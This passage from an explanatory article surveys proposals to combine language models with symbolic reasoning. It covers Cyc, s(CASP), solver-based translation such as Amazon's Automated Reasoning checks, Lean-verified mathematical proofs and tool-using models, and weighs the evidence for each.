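         (location ?object Paris)
         (date ?touch September25-2022))))
```

Writing this requires knowing who the listener is, which depends on the conversation, and deciding what the date applies to. Here it is the date of the touch, but the English could also mean that the object was in Paris on that day.

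Lenat and Marcus thought even the garbled draft might help, because Cyc might find it easier to start from the English and the draft together than from the English alone. They describe three processes that could improve the drafts over time:

- **3a.** The model translates sentences from its training text, or sentences it has generated, into CycL. Cyc repairs each draft and places it in a context. It also checks whether it can already prove or disprove the statement, and whether it could strengthen existing content to accommodate it.
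- **3b.** Cyc takes an assertion it already has and puts it into English, and the model translates the English back into CycL. The original assertion serves as the correct answer, so the model gets a correction and should do better at 3a.
- **3c.** Human editors choose more natural English wordings, and engineers who know CycL adjust Cyc's templates to produce them. Eventually the model might take over the wording.

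Process 3b is a good idea because it provides an almost unlimited supply of practice questions with known answers. But the model would train on Cyc's stilted English, which is more regular than what people write, so the success of 3b depends a good deal on 3c. English can also lose information that CycL keeps. A template might turn both "there is one king for all Swedes" and "each Swede has some king" into "Every Swede has a king", and the model could then only guess which formula the sentence came from.

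Process 3a carries a more serious risk because it could add the language model's confabulations to Cyc, which is supposed to catch them. Cyc can detect a draft that is malformed or contradicts its knowledge base, but a false statement that is well formed and contradicts nothing there would get through. Cyc could then use it as a premise in other arguments.

Researchers have since tried this kind of authorship with other knowledge bases. *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2023) describes a method close to 3b. A generator turned formal meanings into English sentences, which helped a language model learn new dictionary entries for a symbolic system. The process included an automatic quality check.

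The same laboratory went further in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026). It gave Claude 4.5 a knowledge base with about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses, and a short text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. A symbolic analyzer first marked the words it couldn't interpret. One was "holder", which had to mean something a person can insert a fuse into. Claude found that "receptacle" already belonged to the concept CONTAINER, so it proposed a container whose function is holding. No existing concept suited "power panel", so Claude created one for a device that distributes electricity and has a circuit breaker and a door as parts. It drafted nine dictionary entries and two concepts, all of which passed validation against the knowledge base's constraints.

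This is a very small sample, and Nirenburg and colleagues have not measured accuracy at scale. Claude also carried out every acquisition step, including those a separate symbolic program could do, so the validation was not independent. An entry can also be valid but not quite right. Claude put "fuse" under the concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with some added restriction, but somebody has to replace a blown fuse, while a tripped breaker only needs resetting. That difference matters in instructions for replacing a fuse.

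Chaudhri and colleagues, summarizing a workshop of more than 50 researchers, suggest that language models could also interview experts and help casual users contribute to a knowledge base. They still want people to validate what the models produce. Nirenburg and colleagues also hope to have people check entries instead of writing them, which they expect to cut costs dramatically. The saving depends on how much faster it is to check an entry than to write one, which they have not yet measured. Lenat's team included testing in its early estimate of the time per rule, so writing may have taken only part of that time.

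### Further conclusions from a conversation

In the fourth link, Cyc derives new consequences from the most recent statements in a conversation, and either Cyc or the model puts them into English for the model to use. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague is in Tokyo until Friday, and later asks for help planning a lunch with her in Austin on Thursday. Cyc could use the rule that nobody can be in two places at once to conclude that the lunch won't work, and pass this on to the model.

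Lenat and Marcus call Cyc a potentially exponential amplifier of what a model can already express. It would also amplify mistakes. If the translation turned "until Friday" into "from Friday", Cyc would reach a wrong conclusion through valid reasoning. Most correct conclusions would be useless, such as that the colleague's head is also in Tokyo, so the system needs a way to select the few worth mentioning.

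They also suggest that Cyc could add a "semantic feedforward layer" to the model. A feedforward layer is a stage in a language model's calculation that transforms lists of numbers. Lenat and Marcus don't explain how assertions would become such numbers, or how training would adjust a layer made of logic. They compare the idea to Wolfram|Alpha's extension for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT sends questions to that extension as a separate program, so it is closer to the simpler version of the link.

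### Getting English into CycL

The first, third and fourth links, and the filter in the second, all require a reliable translation from English into CycL, which Cyc could not provide. *Using a Distributional Semantic Vector Space with a Knowledge Base for Reasoning* (2016), a paper from outside Cycorp, reports that many English terms matched no expression in ResearchCyc, and it leaves the translation of whole questions for later. Translation is easier when the subject is narrow. In the patient-search project that MIT Technology Review described, doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", but people in open conversation can ask about anything.

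If a language model does the translating, as in the third link, the check in the first link depends on the same kind of system it is supposed to check. Suppose a model writes "No patient in the trial died", which is false, and the translation is "Some patient in the trial did not die", which is true. Cyc confirms the formula, so the user reads a false sentence that Cyc appears to have verified. A translation error could also make Cyc reject a true sentence.

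Researchers differ on how much of this problem remains. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester, *The Role of Logic & Knowledge in AI*, list open issues for reasoners that use a language model, including converting informal English into a form fit for inference and keeping out hallucinated premises. Tudor and colleagues think language models translate between English and logic with high accuracy, and point to chatbots for narrow tasks such as recommending restaurants. GPT-3's one garbled formula is a poor guide to newer models, given how well formed Claude's dictionary entries were. Judging the proposal would require the error rate of a current model translating ordinary text into CycL, which none of these works provides.

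*ABDA-NL* (2026), a system for exploring arguments, reduces the risk by showing the user the exact form of each formal statement before applying it. A language model produces these statements from plain-English facts and rules, and a symbolic engine computes what follows from them. This helps only if the user can read the notation, and it would not work for filtering billions of training sentences.

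### Explaining an answer

In the fifth link, Cyc receives an answer, looks for an argument that supports it, and returns that argument with the provenance of every premise. Lenat and Marcus have medical decisions in mind. Their example is a project, separate from the patient search, that Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic carried out for the US National Library of Medicine. Databases recorded patients' genomes and the diseases that had brought them to the hospital. Statistical methods could find correlations between the two, but these were extremely noisy, because chance alone produces many of them. If 100,000 harmless mutations each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing linked to a disease, about 100 would.

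Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and searched for a chain of causes behind it. In the paper's example, a mutation lies next to a gene, and the gene produces a protein that could catalyze a reaction. Ten steps later, the effects interfere with bone resorption, the body's breakdown of old bone, and the patient develops osteoporosis early. The chain also implied slightly elevated levels of bioactive vitamin D, which the researchers could check for in the patient database.

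Lenat and Marcus report that explaining a given correlation was exponentially faster than having Cyc look for plausible chains unguided. This could be because Cyc can search from both ends when it is given the correlation. If every step has ten possible continuations, a ten-step search from the mutation alone has ten billion routes to consider, while a search that runs five steps forward from the mutation and five steps back from the disease has about 200,000. The project also avoided the translation problem, because its hypotheses came from a database rather than from English sentences.

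Lenat and Marcus don't report how many correlations Cyc examined, how many it could explain, or how often the predictions were right. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how strongly a chain supports a correlation, since a large enough store of biological knowledge might connect almost any gene to almost any disease in ten steps. One could test this by mixing in random pairs of mutations and diseases. If Cyc explained those nearly as often as the real correlations, its explanations would be poor evidence. Even with results, the example would not have tested the full hybrid, because it involves statistical correlations and no language model.

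The osteoporosis chain is a reason to think the correlation reflects a real cause, but the statistical method found the correlation by comparing patients, not by following that chain. In the same way, Cyc could find a good argument for a language model's answer without showing why the model gave it. If a bank's model turned down applicants because of where they lived, and Cyc found a good argument for rejecting them based on their debts, the bank would have a complete audit trail that hid the real reason.

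Nirenburg and colleagues call their account of Claude's steps a "rational reconstruction" and do not claim that it matches what the model computes. *ABDA-NL* avoids this possible mismatch because its engine derives the conclusions and its prompt instructs the model to restate them. However, such a system can reach only the conclusions its knowledge base supports.

### Reception, and Cycorp today

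Marcus described the paper as partly "a call for reconciliation" between symbolic AI and language models. VentureBeat summarized the proposal sympathetically but noted that some scientists consider Cyc a failure and a dead end. Two groups of researchers took up the paper's concerns but looked for alternatives to Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues want an open knowledge resource, partly because restricted access to Cyc makes it hard to build a community around it. Tudor and colleagues adopted the paper's sixteen requirements but proposed meeting them with s(CASP), an open-source logic programming system.

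In 2025 Tudor and colleagues called combining Cyc with a language model "purely an idea for the future". They judged that Cyc fully met seven of the sixteen requirements, partly met three and failed six, while their own system fully met fifteen. They had no access to Cyc and based these scores on argument and examples. They judged that Cyc failed the requirement on quantifiers, although CycL can express quantifiers in full, because they took that requirement to be about reasoning with missing information.

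Nobody appears to have published a working hybrid of Cyc and a modern language model. The 2016 experiment came closest. It combined ResearchCyc with word2vec, a program that learns from text to represent each word as a list of numbers but cannot write sentences.

According to Liu, military and intelligence agencies probably provided half of Cycorp's funding before 2010, and commercial work later provided all of it. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* advertises software for hospital billing, disputes over denied insurance claims, staffing, and forecasting the care patients will need after discharge. The company says more than 200 hospitals trust its products. For billing, it promises "100% accurate" charges with plain-language explanations. In its example, a hospital with 50 newborn intensive care beds bills 20% of its 12,000 patient days a year at too low a level, losing $3,000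 on each, and would gain $7.2 million by correcting them. These figures are assumptions in a sales pitch, and Cycorp cites no independent test of the billing accuracy. It markets Cyc as using codified human knowledge, "not patterns and statistics", and its product pages name no language model as a component.

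## Other ways to combine language models with formal reasoning

In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday common sense, and predicted that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri and colleagues quote the passage and say that AI researchers have still not conclusively settled it. Several groups have meanwhile tried simpler things, joining language models to small logic engines, solvers, proof assistants and ordinary programs. Most of these combinations do without a large store of common sense. They differ in where the knowledge comes from, what does the reasoning and what a user can count on:

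| Combination | Who supplies the knowledge | What does the reasoning | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and Cyc | Cycorp's staff | Cyc's reasoners | People can inspect the argument |
| Language model and s(CASP), a small logic engine | Programmers, or software that learns rules from data | The logic engine | The answer follows from the stored rules and facts |
| Translation to a solver | The text the user supplies | The solver | The answer follows from the translation |
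| Proof assistant | Mathematicians, through shared definitions and earlier proofs | The model finds a proof and the assistant checks it | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Code and tools | Mostly the model's training | The model and the programs it runs | The program ran as written |
| Open knowledge resource (planned) | Many contributors, with human review | Any engine that can read the material | People can trace a statement to its source |

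### A small logic engine

Tudor and colleagues want to replace Cyc and its 1,100 reasoners with s(CASP), a single open-source engine. Their standard example is about birds:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "ab" is short for "abnormal". Something flies if it is a bird and the engine cannot show that it is abnormal. Penguins are abnormal. When someone asks whether Tweety flies, s(CASP) works backwards from the question. It first checks that Tweety is a bird, which is a stored fact. Then it tries to show that Tweety is abnormal, which would require Tweety to be a penguin. It finds no such fact, so the answer is yes. Pengu is stored as both a bird and a penguin, so the engine can show that Pengu is abnormal and cannot conclude that Pengu flies. The steps of the search are also the explanation, and another tool can put them into English.

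s(CASP) saves a lot of work by searching backwards from the question and looking only at what is relevant to it. Many similar systems begin by writing out each rule for every combination of objects it could apply to, so a rule with three variables could become a billion rules in a world of 1,000 objects. Like Cyc, though, s(CASP) misses any exception that nobody has recorded.

A family of learning programs called FOLD can produce the rules from examples, so people don't have to write them by hand. Given the example of Tweety, FOLD produces the rule "birds fly", and given Pengu, it adds the exception for penguins. A language model can translate English into formal facts for the engine, as it does with customers' messages in a restaurant chatbot that Tudor and colleagues describe. The engine then identifies what information is still missing, such as the budget or whether children are coming,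 and uses its rules to pick a restaurant.

Tudor and colleagues add two requirements to the original sixteen. Inconsistency detection means knowing, for instance, that nobody can sit and stand at once, so a person in a chair has to get up before switching on a light across the room. Multiple possible worlds means keeping incompatible situations apart, such as the real world, where fish cannot talk, and a cartoon in which Nemo can. In s(CASP), the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two consistent solutions, one with p and one with q, and the engine can reason within either. Both requirements seem closer to refinements of the original sixteen than additions, since Tudor and colleagues already list spotting contradictions under deduction and use Nemo to illustrate contexts.

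In their own scoring, s(CASP) fully meets every requirement except analogy. Most of the support is demonstrations, either a few lines of code or an earlier application, which show that s(CASP) can express something but not that it does it well. On ethics, for example, they point out that users can easily add constraints, but somebody still has to choose the right ones. They also claim that FOLD is about as accurate as deep learning and that a household planning system often answers in under a second, but the paper contains no new performance measurements.

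The best outside evidence is a guide to dosing the drug clozapine, made by the Finnish company Forsante, which has a certificate under the EU's medical device rules. It shows that s(CASP) can be good enough for a serious but narrow job. For general use, Tudor and colleagues say they still need to build a large foundation of common sense "like Cyc already possesses", which is hard to reconcile with full marks for broad and deep knowledge.

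### Translating the question for a solver

The restaurant chatbot depends on rules that someone prepared in advance. Another approach takes the rules from the input text. A language model translates the text and the question into logic, and a program called a solver works out the answer by looking for proofs or contradictions.

Two systems from 2023 established the method. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can correct a faulty translation. On five sets of logic problems, it did 39.2% better on average than the language model answering directly, and 18.4% better than the model reasoning step by step. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, translates each problem several times and takes the majority answer. On one set of artificial puzzles, a small open model using LINC beat GPT-4 reasoning step by step by 10 percentage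 points. On problems in more natural English, which is harder to translate, GPT-4 did about equally well with and without LINC.

A solver cannot tell whether the translation was right. Suppose a company's policy says that staff can claim a travel allowance only if they live more than 20 kilometers away, and Mira lives 30 kilometers away. Can she claim it? The correct translation is:

- ∀x (Claim(x) → Far(x)): anyone who can claim lives far away.
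- Far(Mira): Mira lives far away.

Nothing follows about whether Mira can claim, since there may be other conditions, such as working full time. Now suppose the model reads "only if" as "if" and reverses the arrow:

- ∀x (Far(x) → Claim(x)): anyone who lives far away can claim.
- Far(Mira): Mira lives far away.

The solver now proves Claim(Mira) in one step. The proof is valid, but Mira may not be entitled to anything.

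Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which is based on this method. A customer supplies a document such as a leave policy, and a language model translates it into rules that people can review. The service then translates a chatbot's answers and tests them against the rules. Chaudhri and colleagues cite it among systems that can also suggest how to resolve an inconsistency. Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). Where correctness matters most, their system translates the same statement several times and checks that the versions are logically equivalent. It exceeded 99% soundness in their tests, meaning it very rarely certified a statement that did not follow from the policy.

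That result is much better than GPT-3's garbled CycL would have suggested. Repeated translation helps most when the errors are independent. If three translations each had an independent one-in-ten chance of making the same mistake, all three would make it only once in a thousand times. In practice they may well share a mistake, because people often write "only if" loosely and models learn from their writing. A system can also reach high soundness by refusing to certify anything doubtful, so a buyer also needs to know how many correct answers it fails to certify.

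Amazon's approach requires little common sense because the policy supplies most of the knowledge. Common sense is still needed where the policy leaves something out. For example, if a policy grants leave for a death in the "immediate family" without defining the term, the solver cannot determine whether a stepfather counts unless someone writes a rule for it or the language model guesses one.

### Proof assistants

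In mathematics, the definitions are exact and the knowledge is already written down. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Lean, the most prominent proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked.

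OpenAI combined a language model with formal reasoning in its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture says they do so only briefly, so the focusing is far weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, that a model at OpenAI found a proof for every dimension on October 18, 2026, using a new auxiliary differential equation, and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction.

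Lean greatly reduces the translation problem because people don't need to check the proof. They still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6 had complete Lean proofs, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

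A Lean proof also covers only the statement it was written for. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many, and that statement needs its own proof.

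Language models have become very good at translating mathematics into Lean. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that, according to Quanta Magazine, contained many errors. In early September a large group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

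This is strong evidence that models can write a demanding formal language at scale, which Lenat and Marcus needed for their third link. CycL would be harder in one respect, because a mistranslation of an everyday sentence may go uncorrected if it is well formed, whereas Lean rejects a faulty proof step and the model can try again.

Common-sense rules also have exceptions, and Lean's logic has no built-in way to withdraw a conclusion. Suppose someone added three axioms to Lean: all birds fly, penguins are birds that do not fly, and Pengu is a penguin. Anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, so Lean would accept a proof that two plus two is five. They could write "all normal birds fly", but would have to define a normal bird. s(CASP) avoids the contradiction by treating "birds fly" as a default, but this gives up the certainty that makes Lean valuable.

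Marcus also sees limits to where the method applies. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he credits the proof to months of guidance from a talented mathematician and to Lean's library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He thinks the library would be of little use in biology or business, and that formal checking is "straightforward in math but difficult to achieve elsewhere". Even in mathematics, where people already agreed on the definitions, mathlib took hundreds of people years to build.

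The same proof raises a problem for anyone who wants explanations, because people can now be certain that a result is true well before anyone understands why. The proof is 250,000 pages long, so a person reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 500 days. Although every step can be inspected, hardly anyone will do so. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

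### Models that write code and use tools

Most people who use a hybrid system never see a logical formula, because their system is a language model that writes and runs programs, searches the web or calls a calculator. If a user asks how many days lie between two dates, the model can write two lines of Python to count them correctly. But if the user meant working days in Scotland, the model has to infer this and supply the dates of Scottish holidays, and Python won't detect a mistake in either step.

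Marcus regards such systems as a vindication. His view of language models on their own has been much less favorable. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he wrongly predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out". In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that neurosymbolic AI was "quietly winning" because leading companies had added symbolic tools to their models. He and Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, have also argued in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that the field needs more than larger models.

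Marcus made his boldest version of this argument in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line component made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He wrote that Anthropic had used classical symbolic AI where it needed reliability, and that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

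An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, responded to the 2025 article by pointing out that almost every computer program contains if-then rules. If giving a model Python counts as a win for Marcus, the commenter wrote, the big companies have been "winning" since 2022. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, has a more basic objection. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He told Nature, in an article that Scientific American also carried, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

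In the same article, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. This is a serious problem for designs like Lenat and Marcus's "semantic feedforward layer", which would put logic inside the network. It matters less for Claude Code, where the model only has to learn when to use an outside program.

The leaked code shows that Claude Code has a substantial symbolic part, but not how much that part contributes. Someone could test this by running the same program with a weaker model, and the original model with a much simpler program, and seeing which change lowers performance more. Marcus reports no such comparison, so his claim that the gains did not come from scaling goes beyond his evidence.

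After OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside the company knew whether Lean had helped the model find the proofs or had only checked finished ones. If Lean only checked them, the language model made the discoveries. The dates of the local smoothing proof suggest that the model found it before OpenAI put it into Lean. Most of the 372 results had no complete Lean proof. Lean could still have contributed during training, by providing feedback on which of the model's proofs were correct, and Marcus is right that OpenAI should say whether it did.

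These examples do little to support the case for Cyc. Python, Lean and Claude Code's if-then rules contain no knowledge about horses, barns or people's daughters, so any such knowledge these systems use comes from the language model. Marcus himself calls neurosymbolic AI "just the *starting point*" and says trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world. By his own account, then, these systems vindicate combining neural networks with symbolic programs, but the case for a store of common sense still has to be made.

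### An open successor to Cyc

Chaudhri and colleagues make that case in their summary of a workshop at AAAI 2025, a major AI conference. They argue that each robotics project must now build its own knowledge of everyday objects and tasks, and that systems for detecting false statements rely heavily on human experts because there is no trusted source to check against. Existing public collections are too simple. ConceptNet can record that people use a knife for cutting, but it stores only triples, which can't easily represent a drug that raises a gene's activity in one setting and lowers it in another.

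Their plan differs from Cyc mainly in how people would build and share the knowledge. It is modeled on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish neural networks for others to use. Contributors would publish modules of knowledge organized around practical tasks, and engineers could install each one with a single command. Visitors could try reasoning programs on the site without a license. The modules would be open source, unlike Cyc. A "virtual institute" would start the project, and a nonprofit foundation would run it. Language models would be among the first users.

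Each formal statement would come with its source, such as a text, image or video, and the context in which it holds. Chaudhri and colleagues do not want to spend years choosing one ideal formal language, so they list several candidates, including s(CASP) and Lean. Allowing several languages makes it easier to contribute but harder to combine the results. They compare knowledge formats to image formats, but anyone can convert a JPEG into a PNG, while knowledge written for one reasoning system usually can't be used in another. Conversion is difficult for the bird rules, for example, because "birds fly" has exceptions in s(CASP), and a direct translation into Lean would turn it into a false axiom.

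They also want better tests than Cyc ever had. They suggest using Cyc's knowledge base to produce tests that examine the reasoning steps and individual pieces of knowledge behind each answer, as well as scoring the answer itself. Another test of the project would be whether adding a module improves performance on a real task. That would be the most useful test for language models, since they already contain much of the knowledge the modules would provide. Someone could give the same model the same tasks with and without a module and count the errors.

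The project would need many skilled contributors, but Chaudhri and colleagues cite a report that academic jobs and student numbers in knowledge representation have steadily declined. They worry that universities will not replace the people who teach it now.
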